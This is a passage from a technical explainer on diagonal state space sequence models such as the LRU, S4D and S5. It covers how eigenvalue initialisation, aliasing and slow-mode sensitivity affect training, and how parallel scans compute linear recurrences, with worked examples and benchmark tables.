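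Orvieto and colleagues added these features one at a time in 2023. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Recurrence | Pixel sequences (sCIFAR) | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance |
| Diagonal, training real and imaginary parts | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance |
| Diagonal, training ν and θ | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| The same with ν = exp(ν_log) | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
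| With tuned ring radii | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| With input scaling (full LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |

On pixel sequences, most of the gain came from making the matrix diagonal. On Pathfinder, where the network has to decide whether a dashed line connects two points in an image, most of the gain came from switching to polar form and above all from guaranteeing stability. The 65.4% has a standard error of 9 points over three runs, so those runs differed widely. Guaranteed stability also made slower modes usable. Raising r_max to 0.99 still improved accuracy on pixel sequences, whereas without the guarantee accuracy began to fall once r_max passed 0.9.

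Path-X, the same puzzle as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, required restricting the starting angles to between 0 and π/10 as well as scaling the input. With both changes, the network reached 94.2% on the test set. Restricting the angles without scaling failed. With scaling alone, the network began to fit the training data but remained at chance on the test set, and without scaling it stayed at chance even on the training data.

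Their explanation is that when the angles cover the full circle, most modes oscillate rapidly. Half of them have a period of four steps or less, so a mode that decays slowly can oscillate thousands of times over a Path-X sequence and respond to local patterns that happen to occur in the training images. Restricting the angles to at most π/10 makes every period at least 20 steps. S4D-Lin has a similar restriction built in. With Δ = 0.001 and 128 modes, its eigenvalues have a magnitude of 0.9995 and angles between 0 and about π/8, so they lie on an arc close to the unit circle.

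### Why slow modes are hard to train

Keeping |λ| below 1 prevents the state from exploding, but slow modes remain difficult to train. *Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) attributes this to the repeated use of the same λ. A small change to λ alters every update, and the effects accumulate over many updates in a mode with a long memory.

Take one real mode, x_k = λ x_(k-1) + u_k, and write s_k for the derivative of x_k with respect to λ. Differentiating the update gives

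s_k = λ s_(k-1) + x_(k-1).

The sensitivity s is itself a linear recurrence with the same λ, and its input is the mode's state. The input sequence has thus passed through the same slow decay twice, so s grows faster than x as λ approaches 1. For white noise of variance 1, the mean square of s is

(1 + λ²)/(1 - λ²)³,

which is about 264 at λ = 0.9 and 251,000 at λ = 0.99. Correlated inputs make it worse. For a constant input of 1 the value is 1/(1 - λ)⁴, or 10,000 at 0.9 and 100 million at 0.99.

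Both features of the LRU reduce this sensitivity. Input scaling multiplies the mean square by 1 - λ². Training ν_log instead of λ multiplies it by the square of λ ln λ, which is the derivative of λ with respect to ν_log. For white noise, with the scaling factor treated as a constant when differentiating, this gives:

| λ | Time constant (steps) | Sensitivity to λ | With input scaling | With scaling, to ν_log |
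|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 264 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 251,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 250 million | 500,000 | 0.50 |

So for white-noise inputs, a step of a given size in ν_log has about the same effect on a fast mode as on a slow one. Zucchet and Orvieto show that for correlated inputs, the same formulas reduce the growth but don't remove it.

Their experiments also help explain why the diagonal layer beat the dense one by 14 points on pixel sequences. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to imitate random linear systems with 10 hidden units. When the systems had long memories, the LRU did far better than a dense linear network with ten times as many parameters. Most of the advantage came from splitting the dense matrix into small independent blocks, and little from input scaling or the exponential formula. In networks with four hidden units, the curvature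 of the loss at the optimum was about equally extreme for dense and diagonal layers, but in the diagonal layer the steep directions lined up with a few individual parameters. Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, it can take small steps for those few and normal steps for the others. In a dense matrix every entry affects every eigenvalue, so Adam has to take small steps for every parameter.

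There is no comparable remedy for the angle. Zucchet and Orvieto studied a single mode learning to imitate another, with white-noise input and input scaling on both. When the magnitudes already agree, the curvature of the loss with respect to the angle at the solution is

|λ|²(1 + |λ|²)/(1 - |λ|²)²,

or about 41 at a magnitude of 0.9 and 4,900 at 0.99. Their loss formula also shows how narrow the valley is. At 0.99 the loss is 0 when the angles agree. It is already 0.49 when they differ by 0.02 radians, or about one degree, and 0.95 at 0.1 radians. Beyond that it is nearly flat, at about 0.99. A mode whose frequency is well off therefore gets almost no indication of which way to move.

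One could rescale the angle so that its sensitivity no longer depends on memory. The rescaling has to depend on the magnitude, and it makes the flat region even flatter. Zucchet and Orvieto tried it on a mode with magnitude 0.99 whose angle started at π/4 and had to reach π/100. With the rescaled angle, training got stuck in a nearby valley, whereas with the plain angle Adam handled the sharp curvature. They also measured gradients in untrained networks with four recurrent layers on a language task. As they lengthened the memory of the LRU layers, only the gradients of the angles exploded. They suggest this difficulty may be why the designers of several later models found no benefit in complex eigenvalues.

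### Decay, frequency and aliasing in S4D

S4D has a further difficulty, because a single step size Δ sets both decay and frequency in each channel. Doubling Δ halves the time constant and the period of every mode in the channel. A mode makes ω/(2πα) turns per time constant, regardless of Δ. In S4D-Lin, this number is exactly n for mode n at initialisation, and training can change it only by changing α or ω for individual modes. Orvieto and colleagues found in their S4 ablations that giving the eigenvalue and the input weight separate step sizes did not lower accuracy, so sharing a step size between these two is a by-product of the continuous-time derivation and brings no evident benefit.

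In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) point to this link as the reason S4D is sensitive to Δ. If Δ is too small, all of a channel's modes fall in a narrow band of low frequencies. If it is too large, the modes alias: different continuous frequencies become the same discrete one. Turns of θ and θ + 2π per step are indistinguishable, and if the layer keeps only the real part, so are θ and -θ. Under the zero-order hold, keeping Δ|ω| < π for every mode prevents aliasing.

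The usual starting values often violate the no-aliasing condition, which for S4D-Lin is n < 1/Δ. At Δ = 0.1, mode 31 has a nominal angle of 9.74 radians, which is equivalent to -2.83, so its actual period is 2.2 steps rather than the 0.65 given by 2π/(Δω). Mode 11 duplicates mode 9, mode 12 duplicates mode 8, and so on, so the 32 modes cover only 11 different frequencies. With the standard range of Δ, about a quarter of S4D-Lin channels start with at least one mode over the limit, as do about 80% of S4D-Inv channels with N = 64. S4D-Inv performs well despite the aliasing, but the duplicate modes waste parameters until training separates them.

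The bilinear rule, which the standard version of S4D uses, avoids aliasing. It sets λ = (1 + Δa/2)/(1 - Δa/2), which turns a lightly damped frequency ω into an angle of about 2·arctan(Δω/2), always less than π. But it also compresses high frequencies into angles just below π and slows their decay. Mode 31 at Δ = 0.1 has a time constant of 20 steps under the zero-order hold and about 494 under the bilinear rule. Gu and colleagues found hardly any difference in accuracy between the two rules (85.2% against 85.0% on pixel sequences), but anyone computing decay rates from a saved S4D model has to know which rule it used.

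The remedy of Solozabal and colleagues, S4D-DFouT, drops Δ and places the discrete eigenvalues directly:

λ_n = exp(-ξ_n/2 + i2πn/N).

The angles are evenly spaced around the circle, as in the discrete Fourier transform, and the trainable damping ξ controls only the decay. To stop the channels of a layer from duplicating one another, all the angles in channel h of H are shifted by 2π(h-1)/(NH), so that the angles of all the channels together form one fine, even grid. For real inputs, each channel keeps only the positive frequencies.

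They illustrate the advantage with a layer that has to reproduce its input 1,000 steps later. In S4D-Lin without decay, mode 1 has a period of 2/Δ steps, and every other mode completes a whole number of turns in that time. At Δ = 0.002 all the modes therefore line up at step 1,000 and can form a sharp spike there. At Δ = 0.003 they line up every 667 steps, and the reconstruction error was large. S4D-DFouT learned the delay without any such tuning. (Their proposition that the S4D-Lin kernel is largest only at step 1,000 is not quite right, because undamped modes line up just as well at steps 0 and 2,000.)

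The most striking result is on PathX-256, a version of Path-X with sequences of 65,536 steps. S4D-DFouT reached 87.9%, and Solozabal and colleagues report that no earlier model had learned the task from scratch. A previous S4 model had scored 87.1% after preliminary training on the task's own inputs. Elsewhere the gains are small or absent:

| Task | S4D-Lin | S4D-DFouT |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 60.5 | 61.9 |
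| Text | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Retrieval | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Image | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Pathfinder | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Path-X | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| Spoken words | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Spoken words, tested at half the sampling rate | 91.6 | 93.9 |

S4D-DFouT also did worse than S4D-Lin on all three medical signals tested. It has no Δ to choose, so there is no need to guess a frequency scale, but it still needs a range for the damping ξ, which determines the memory length. On most tasks ξ started between 0.001 and 0.1, but the minimum was lowered to 0.0001 for the two Path-X tasks, which raises the longest time constant from 2,000 to 20,000 steps.

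### Fitting the starting values to the data

The size of a slow mode's state depends on how similar successive inputs are, and the input scalings in S4D and the LRU suit different kinds of input. With α = 1/2, S4D's input weight is about Δ and the LRU's scaling factor is about √Δ, a 32-fold difference at Δ = 0.001. Under a constant input of 1, the unscaled state of a mode that does not oscillate grows to 1/(1 - λ), or about 2/Δ, so a weight of Δ keeps it moderate. Under white noise, its typical size is only about 1/√Δ, so √Δ is the right weight. The LRU's factor can therefore be far too large for slowly varying inputs. With λ = 0.999 and a constant input of 1, the scaled state reaches about 45. The problem disappears when averaged over a full circle of angles, because a constant input barely excites oscillating modes, but it returns with the small angles used for Path-X.

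Liu and Li (2025), in *Autocorrelation Matters*, turn this dependence into a rule for Δ. They consider the autocorrelation matrix, whose entries are the average products of the inputs at each pair of steps, and call on its largest eigenvalue, μ. For a diagonal layer with N modes, random output weights and no growing modes, the mean square of the final output after L steps is at most

Δ²N²Lμ.

To keep this bounded as sequences get longer, Δ should shrink like 1/√(Lμ). Independent inputs with variance 1 give μ = 1, so Δ should scale as 1/√L, while a constant input gives μ = L, so Δ should scale as 1/L. For 1,024 steps, these scales are about 0.031 and 0.001. For images flattened to pixel sequences, μ grew almost in proportion to L, which supports the usual 1/L. On a copying task with independent inputs, a minimum Δ of 1/√L consistently beat 1/L.

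The bound is loose for ordinary S4D layers. With α = 1/2, the output stayed stable for every tested scaling of Δ, from L^(-1) to L^(-1/4). The rule becomes important if α starts at zero, so that the modes do not decay. Liu and Li recommend this for tasks that depend on inputs from far back. In one test, a layer with 32 modes had to add the first and last of 128 inputs. It learned the required spike at the far end of the kernel when α started at zero, but struggled when α started at 1/2.

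On the Long Range Arena, they set α to zero in a random 10% of channels and averaged 87.1% accuracy, against 84.9% for S4D. Accuracy on Path-X rose from 92.0% to 97.6%. The S4D scores are identical to those in the original S4D paper, so part of the gap may come from differences in training. They also left out the usual constraint on α, and after training about 3% of the modes had a real part of zero or above. Such modes never decay, so -1/ln|λ| is no longer a time constant for them.

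Liu and Li also study the spacing of the frequencies. They hold the eigenvalues fixed, use white noise as input and train only the output weights, which are real, so the problem is convex. Its difficulty depends on how similar the modes' responses are. For frequencies spaced π apart, as in S4D-Lin, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature stays below about 7 however many modes there are. For the purely real eigenvalues -1, -2, -3, ..., it grows exponentially with the number of modes, which is consistent with that initialisation's poor scores. But wide spacing does not help if the task's own frequencies are close together and fall between the modes. Ideally, one would estimate the kernel that the task requires, take its Fourier transform and place the modes at its main frequencies, as far apart as possible, but Liu and Li concede that recovering this kernel accurately from real data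 is hard.

### How far training moves the modes

The starting values matter because gradient descent often fails to move a mode from a bad frequency to a useful one. The S4D networks whose frequencies started 100 times too high or too low lost accuracy even though their eigenvalues were trainable. On Path-X, the LRU never recovered when its angles were initialised over the full circle. Both failures are consistent with the narrow valleys that Zucchet and Orvieto describe. A slow mode responds only to frequencies within roughly 1 - |λ| radians of its own, so training does little to move it towards a distant frequency. A layer therefore has a frequency bias, meaning that it most easily learns patterns whose frequencies are close to those it starts with.

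Solozabal and colleagues found more direct signs of this in networks trained on pixel sequences. S4D-DFouT's eigenvalues were still spread over the half-circle where they had started. In S4D-Lin networks, only first-layer channels with Δ in a narrow range amplified any frequency appreciably. The kernels had peaks every 32 steps, the width of an image row. Training seems to have selected channels with suitable frequencies and left the others nearly inactive.

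They also got S4D-Lin to solve Path-X, on which it had previously failed, by raising the maximum initial Δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Image rows in Path-X are 128 pixels wide, and mode 1 has a period of 128 steps only if Δ is about 0.016, which is above the old maximum. Matching the row width is a plausible explanation for the improvement but not a conclusive one, because mode 2 could already have that period in the old range, and a larger Δ also shortens the memory.

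Freezing the eigenvalues tests how much training them helps. When Gu and colleagues froze the continuous-time eigenvalues and input weights of S4D-Lin, accuracy dropped only from 85.8% to 85.0% on pixel sequences, but from 89.6% to 75.6% on spoken words. They suspect that training had made up for a poor choice of Δ on the spoken words. Those recordings have 16,000 steps, while the longest initial time constant is 2,000 steps, so training may have helped more by lengthening the modes' memories than by changing their frequencies.

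Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, repeated the comparison on the whole Long Range Arena, with six runs per setting. The best runs with S4D-Inv starting values scored:

| Task | Trained eigenvalues | Fixed eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| Text | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| Image | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Pathfinder | 91.0 | 89.9 |
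| Path-X | 92.2 | 93.2 |

They conclude that fixing the eigenvalues can be better than training them. That goes too far, because their trained networks are weak compared with the original S4D-Inv, which scored 91.1% on Retrieval and 93.8% on Pathfinder with trained eigenvalues. The results do show that a well-chosen fixed set comes close to trained eigenvalues, but a poorly chosen one doesn't. Using the eigenvalues of random matrices, they got 82.0% on Path-X with fixed eigenvalues and 87.7% with trained ones, so training recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

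Guan and colleagues also measured how accurately a linear readout of the state could reconstruct the input from a given number of steps ago. Training on Pathfinder lengthened this memory somewhat, but the layers with poor starting values still had less memory after training than the S4D layers had before it. Their analysis of the gradient suggests that this is because, with fixed eigenvalues and random inputs, inputs that the state no longer retains contribute nothing to the update of the output weights, and nothing in gradient descent specifically extends the memory to reach them.

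None of these experiments reported how far individual modes moved, so "training barely changes the frequencies" is an inference, better supported for image tasks than for speech. It is still a good reason not to read a trained spectrum as a description of the data. At initialisation, an S4D-Inv layer already has many slow modes and a few very fast ones, and an S4D-Lin channel with Δ = 0.001 has a mode with a period of 64.5 steps, whether or not the data contain such a rhythm.

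The obvious control is to save the eigenvalues before training and compare each mode with its initial value. The width of the mode's frequency response is a natural unit for measuring the shift. For a mode with magnitude 0.99, a shift of 0.001 radians hardly matters, but a shift of 0.05 radians moves it to a different part of the spectrum. In S4D, the comparison should also separate changes in Δ, which move all the modes of a channel together, from changes in a single mode's ω. If a frequency has not moved, the mode's residue is a better guide to what the layer learned, because the layer can use or ignore a frequency by changing the residue alone. A stricter test is to train several networks from different initial frequencies. A period that appears in all of them is much more likely to come from the data.

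## Computing every time step at once with a parallel scan

On a Path-X image, each mode makes 16,384 updates, and a loop has to finish each one before starting the next. An update is only one multiplication and one addition, so most of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units would sit idle. A parallel scan computes all 16,384 states in as few as 14 rounds of simultaneous operations, and apart from rounding it gives the same states as the loop.

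### Why a linear recurrence can skip ahead

A processor assigned to the second half of a sequence can start before the first half is finished, by computing how the second half will transform any incoming state. Recurrences nevertheless "seem inherently sequential" (Zhang, Vinaithirthan and colleagues, *Vectorizing Recurrences over Semirings*, 2026), since the formula for x_k contains x_(k-1).

For a single mode, write a step as a pair (a, b), which stands for the function h → a·h + b. Here a is the eigenvalue λ, and b is the whole input term, the input times its weight. Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) to a state h gives

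a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

The result has the same form, so another pair describes the two steps together:

(a₁, b₁) • (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂).

Repeating this reduces any stretch of the sequence, however long, to two numbers. This doesn't work for a recurrence with a tanh in it. Two tanh steps in a row give tanh(a₂·tanh(a₁h + b₁) + b₂), which can't be rewritten as a single tanh step with different values of a and b, so the formula gets longer with every step.

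Circuit designers met the same problem in binary addition, where the carry seems to have to move through the columns one at a time. Each column either passes an incoming carry on, blocks it, or produces a carry whether or not one comes in. Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these three things, so a circuit can combine columns before the incoming carry has been computed. *Parallel Prefix Computation* (Ladner and Fischer, 1980) extended this to any machine with finitely many states by describing each step as a table that lists the next state for each current state. A mode's state can be any complex number, so the pair (a, b) replaces the table.

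Combining pairs is useful because the grouping doesn't matter, which is what "associative" means. For three steps, the two possible groupings are

((a₁, b₁) • (a₂, b₂)) • (a₃, b₃) = (a₃a₂a₁, a₃(a₂b₁ + b₂) + b₃),

(a₁, b₁) • ((a₂, b₂) • (a₃, b₃)) = (a₃a₂a₁, a₃a₂b₁ + (a₃b₂ + b₃)).

Multiplying out the bracket in the first line gives the second. The proof requires only that sums can be regrouped, that a₃(a₂b₁) equals (a₃a₂)b₁, and that multiplication distributes over addition. In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, Martin and Cundy (2017) take these conditions from the computer scientist Guy Blelloch. Matrices and vectors satisfy all three, so the rule also works for a dense transition matrix. Zhang and colleagues replace addition with taking a minimum, and multiplication with addition, which covers problems such as computing distances in an image.

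A scan can regroup the steps but must keep them in order, because swapping two steps can change the result. For example, (0.5, 1) • (0.5, 2) is (0.25, 2.5), but (0.5, 2) • (0.5, 1) is (0.25, 2).

### Four inputs by hand

If a mode has λ = 0.5, an input weight of 1 and a starting state of zero, and its inputs at steps 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, a loop computes the states 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125.

A scan starts from the pairs (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 4). In the first round it combines steps 1 and 2 into (0.25, 2.5) and, at the same time, steps 3 and 4 into (0.25, 5.5). In the second round it combines these two results:

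(0.25, 2.5) • (0.25, 5.5) = (0.0625, 0.25·2.5 + 5.5) = (0.0625, 6.125).

In the second round, the scan also combines (0.25, 2.5) with (0.5, 3) to get (0.125, 4.25). Because the starting state is zero, the second number in each pair that begins at step 1 is the state. The first number matters only when the starting state is nonzero. With a starting state of 8, the last state would be 0.0625·8 + 6.125 = 6.625.

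With λ = 0.5i, the mode also turns by 90 degrees at each step, and the same inputs give the states 1, 2 + 0.5i, 2.75 + i and 3.5 + 1.375i. A layer that contains both modes applies the combining rule to each of them separately:

| Steps combined | Mode with λ = 0.5 | Mode with λ = 0.5i |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (0.25, 2.5) | (-0.25, 2 + 0.5i) |
| 3–4 | (0.25, 5.5) | (-0.25, 4 + 1.5i) |
| 1–3 | (0.125, 4.25) | (-0.125i, 2.75 + i) |
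| 1–4 | (0.0625, 6.125) | (0.0625, 3.5 + 1.375i) |

No entry in one column depends on the other column. A third mode would add another column of arithmetic but no extra round.

### Two schedules for eight steps

Longer sequences leave a choice of which pairs to combine when. One schedule minimises the number of rounds. Kogge and Stone (1972), in *A Parallel Algorithm for the Efficient Solution of a General Class*, call the technique recursive doubling, and computer scientists also know the schedule as the Hillis–Steele scan. In the first round, every position combines with the position one step earlier. In the second round it combines with the one two steps earlier, and in the third with the one four steps earlier. For inputs 1 to 8 and λ = 0.5, the second numbers of the pairs develop like this:

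| Step | Input | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 (the state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.125 | 6.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8.063 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 9.875 | 10.031 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 11.75 | 12.016 |
| 8 | 8 | 11.5 | 13.625 | 14.008 |

Each round doubles the number of steps a position covers, until it reaches the start of the sequence. For 8 steps, the three rounds take 7, 6 and 4 combinations, or 17 in total, whereas a loop needs 7. For L steps, where L is a power of two, the scan takes L·log₂L - L + 1 combinations.

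In each round of the scan, every position must read the values from before that round. SDSU's *Theory of Parallel Algorithms* overwrites the list in place, which is correct only if all processors read before any of them writes. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2024) avoid this problem by putting each round's results in a new list.

Blelloch's schedule does less work in more rounds. Its first half, the up-sweep, combines neighbours into ever longer stretches:

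1. Steps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 give 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 11.5.
2. Steps 1–4 and 5–8 give 6.125 and 13.625.
3. Steps 1–8 give 14.008.

The up-sweep takes 7 combinations and yields the states at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8. The down-sweep then combines the state at step 4 with the stretch 5–6 to get the state at step 6, 0.25·6.125 + 8.5 = 10.031. Finally, it extends the states at steps 2, 4 and 6 by one step each to get those at steps 3, 5 and 7. The down-sweep adds 4 combinations, for a total of 11. The state at step 6 depends only on results from the first two rounds, so a program can compute it alongside the last combination of the up-sweep and finish in four rounds.

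Textbooks usually describe the down-sweep as a pass down a tree. Each node holds the combination of everything before its stretch. The left child gets the same value, and the right child gets that value combined with the left child's total. At the bottom, each position holds the state before its step, so the list has to shift by one. This version takes 7 combinations in each direction and six rounds in total, but three of the combinations involve an empty stretch and change nothing.

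The Georgia Tech slides give the rule for the right child as the left child's total plus the incoming value. The order doesn't matter for ordinary sums, but for pairs the incoming value must go on the left of •. The state at step 6 is 10.031 with the correct order and 6.656 with the operands swapped.

A scan can use the fewest possible rounds with less work than recursive doubling. For eight steps, one can scan steps 1–4 and steps 5–8 separately, which takes two rounds and four combinations per half, and then combine the result for steps 1–4 with each of the four results from the second half. This takes 12 combinations in three rounds. Ladner and Fischer refine this layout so that the total stays below 4L for any length. The drawback is that half of the positions read the midpoint state at once in the last round, whereas in recursive doubling at most two positions read any one result.

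| Schedule | Combinations, 8 steps | Rounds, 8 steps | Combinations, 16,384 steps | Rounds, 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 7 | 7 | 16,383 | 16,383 |
| Recursive doubling | 17 | 3 | 212,993 | 14 |
| Up-sweep and down-sweep | 11 | 4 | 32,752 | 26 |
| Ladner and Fischer, fewest rounds | 12 | 3 | 61,356 | 14 |

These round counts apply when each simultaneous combination has its own processor. With fewer processors, Martin and Cundy cut the sequence into one stretch per processor. Each processor first reduces its stretch to a single pair. A short scan over these pairs then finds the state at the start of every stretch, and each processor runs an ordinary loop from that state. In the example with two processors, the second one can reduce steps 5–8 to (0.0625, 13.625) before the state at step 4 is available. Once it receives that state, 6.125, it can run its loop and end at 14.008.

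In a time-invariant layer, half of the multiplications in a general scan are redundant. Each combination takes two multiplications per mode, one for a₂a₁ and one for a₂b₁. When λ is the same at every step, all stretches of equal length have the same first number. Recursive doubling then needs only λ, λ², λ⁴ and so on, which takes 13 squarings per mode for 16,384 steps. A general scan routine instead computes the first number separately at every position.

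Zhang and colleagues reach the same shortcut by rewriting the recurrence. Substituting x_k = λx_(k-1) + u_k into itself gives

x_k = λ²x_(k-2) + (u_k + λu_(k-1)),

and the terms in brackets are the "After round 1" column of the table. They call this rewriting dilation, and they also apply it to recurrences that look back two steps. Such a recurrence can represent a conjugate pair of modes without complex numbers. Their example is the filter f_k = 1.8f_(k-1) - 0.9f_(k-2) + g_k, whose eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i. One dilation turns it into

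f_k = 1.44f_(k-2) - 0.81f_(k-4) + g_k + 1.8g_(k-1) + 0.9g_(k-2).

The new coefficients, 1.44 and -0.81, are the sum and the negated product of the squared eigenvalues, 0.72 ± 0.54i. Two neighbouring outputs no longer depend on each other, so a processor can compute them at the same time.

### What the diagonal form saves

The combining rule works for a dense transition matrix, but it is expensive there. Each pair consists of an N×N matrix and a vector of N numbers. Multiplying two such matrices takes N³ multiplications and applying one to the vector takes N², against N for either operation in diagonal form. With N = 64:

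| | Dense transition | Diagonal transition |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a loop | 4,096 | 64 |
| One combination, transition part | 262,144 | 64 |
| One combination, state part | 4,096 | 64 |

A dense combination therefore costs 65 times as much as a dense loop step, and a diagonal combination only twice as much as a diagonal loop step. Martin and Cundy estimate the cost of a scan on p processors and find that, for long sequences, a diagonal scan needs just three processors to match a loop. Their formula for the dense case gives a break-even point of about 128 processors at N = 64. (The speed-up they print for the diagonal case lacks a factor p in one term. Their own costs imply pL/(3(L + p·log₂p)), so 1,024 processors would speed up a sequence of 16,384 steps about 210-fold, whereas the printed version gives 341.)

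If the dense matrix is the same at every step, a specialised program could need only 13 matrix products, just as the diagonal layer needs only 13 squarings. But each combination would still need 4,096 multiplications for the state part, compared with 64 in the diagonal layer.

Block-diagonal matrices take more computation to multiply than diagonal ones and less than dense ones. In *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fan, Chi and Rudnicky (2023) use input-dependent blocks of size 8, which do not have a shared set of modes. Multiplying two transition matrices with eight such blocks takes 8·8³ = 4,096 scalar multiplications. In their test on sequences of 500 steps, this scan was no faster than a loop, but it was faster once they reduced the block size to 1.

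### The backward pass is a scan in reverse

Training also needs to know how much each state affects the loss. Write e_k for the effect of x_k through the output at step k alone, and g_k for its total effect. The state x_k also enters x_(k+1), multiplied by λ, so

g_k = e_k + λg_(k+1),

starting from g_L = e_L at the last step. This is the original recurrence running from the end of the sequence to the beginning. A program can reverse the list, use the same combining rule and reverse the result, as Martin and Cundy do for layers whose λ changes from step to step. For complex modes, some software uses the conjugate of λ here, depending on how it defines complex gradients.

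If the loss in the four-input example with λ = 0.5 is the sum of the four states, then every e_k is 1, and working backwards gives g₄ = 1, g₃ = 1.5, g₂ = 1.75 and g₁ = 1.875. An input at step 1 affects the loss nearly twice as much as an input at step 4 because it persists in all the later states.

The gradient with respect to λ combines both scans. At each step, λ multiplies the previous state, so its total effect is the sum of g_k·x_(k-1):

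1.75·1 + 1.5·2.5 + 1·4.25 = 9.75.

The sensitivity recurrence from the previous section, s_k = λs_(k-1) + x_(k-1), gives the values 0, 1, 3 and 5.75, which also add up to 9.75. With the reverse scan, though, one pass over the sequence is enough to compute the gradients of λ, the input weights and the inputs. It doesn't make slow modes easier to train, since it computes the same gradient.

The forward pass can also use reverse scans. For the Long Range Arena and spoken words, Smith and colleagues use bidirectional layers, which read the sequence in both directions.

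### Scan, convolution or loop

S4D computes the kernel first and then applies it to the whole sequence at once by convolution, instead of using a scan. The kernel is the row of residues times a Vandermonde matrix, whose row n contains the powers 1, λ_n, λ_n², and so on. The annotated code by Gu and colleagues adds up the N terms at each of the L positions, which takes on the order of N·L operations, although faster methods exist in theory.

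The program then takes the Fourier transforms of the kernel and the input, multiplies them entry by entry and transforms the result back. This takes on the order of L·log L operations. The program has to pad both lists with zeros first, because otherwise inputs from the end of the sequence are added to outputs at the beginning. For example, the mode with λ = 0.5 has the kernel 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. With padding, the last output for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 is 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 6.125, as before. Without padding, the first output would be 4 instead of 1.

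Whether a convolution or a scan takes less compute depends on how the layer is organised. S4D has a separate system for each channel, so it needs only one convolution kernel per channel. The kernel depends only on the weights, so the program adds up the modes once and uses the result for every sequence in a batch. A scan would have to run all the modes on every sequence. With 128 channels and 64 states per channel, it would compute 8,192 numbers per step for each sequence.

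With convolution, S5's single shared system would need a separate kernel for each pair of input and output channels, or 16,384 kernels for 128 channels. A scan runs the modes only once, and the Path-X model of Smith and colleagues has a state of only 256 numbers. They prove that if the state size grows in proportion to the number of channels, S5 needs time and memory of the same order as S4.

A scan also works when λ changes between steps. Smith and colleagues used this on a pendulum task with 50 video frames taken at irregular times. They based each step's transition on the time since the last frame and got a mean squared error of 0.0034, compared with 0.0067 for a version that ignored the intervals. A single fixed kernel cannot handle such data, because the effect of an old frame depends on how much time has passed, not how many frames.

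When a model generates a sequence, each output becomes part of the next input, so the time steps cannot be computed in parallel. A plain loop is then the best choice, and the transition takes N multiplications per step. Martin and Cundy note that a scan speeds up inference only if the whole input is available at the start. A model can therefore scan a prompt, keep the last state and generate the output with a loop. A convolution does not produce that last state, so the program has to compute it separately.

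The same difference matters to anyone who wants to observe the modes. A loop and a scan both compute the state of each mode at every step, whereas a convolution combines the modes into one kernel before applying it to the inputs. Suppose a layer has the modes 0.5 and 0.5i, each with input and output weights of 1. After taking the real part, its kernel is 2, 0.5, 0, 0.125, and the last output for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 is 9.625. The scan computes each mode's contribution separately, 6.125 from the first and 3.5 from the second. The convolution computes only the total, which infinitely many other splits would also produce.

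An S4D model trained with convolutions can still be studied in this way, because the weights are the same in both forms. The annotated code includes a test showing that the convolution and the step-by-step recurrence agree on a 16-step sequence. One can load the trained weights, run the model as a scan or loop with the same discretisation rule, and record the states. However, only the final results of a scan are states. The intermediate value 13.625 in the table above, for example, is what the mode would have reached at step 8 if it had started from zero after step 4, and it never occurs in the loop.

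### From the Illiac IV to S5

Kogge and Stone developed recursive doubling for early parallel computers such as the Illiac IV. They wanted a general method for recurrences in which each value depends on the previous m values. Grouping the last m values into a vector turns such a recurrence into one that depends only on the previous step, with a matrix as the coefficient instead of a number. In 1980, Ladner and Fischer used circuits to show that a scan can run in the fewest possible rounds with only a constant factor more work than a loop. In 1990, Blelloch treated the scan as a basic building block of parallel programs and included the general rule for linear recurrences. According to Harris, Sengupta and Owens in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, Blelloch used running sums as an example of a computation that only seems sequential.

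Martin and Cundy brought the method to neural networks in 2017. They pointed out that several existing recurrent layers were already linear in their state and could use a scan without changing their results. They also designed a variant of the LSTM, a popular nonlinear recurrent network, in which a linear recurrence carries information from step to step. They trained this variant on sequences of 1,048,576 steps in which the correct answer depended only on the first element.

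Unlike in S4D and the LRU, the decay factors in Martin and Cundy's layers depend on the input and are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the modes fade but never oscillate. Martin and Cundy considered using one fixed matrix for all steps but rejected it, writing, "The same rotation at every element seems unlikely to be useful". Yet an oscillating mode applies a fixed rotation at every step, and S4 later solved Path-X with such modes. In 2022, S5 combined the two approaches by computing fixed, oscillating modes with a scan.

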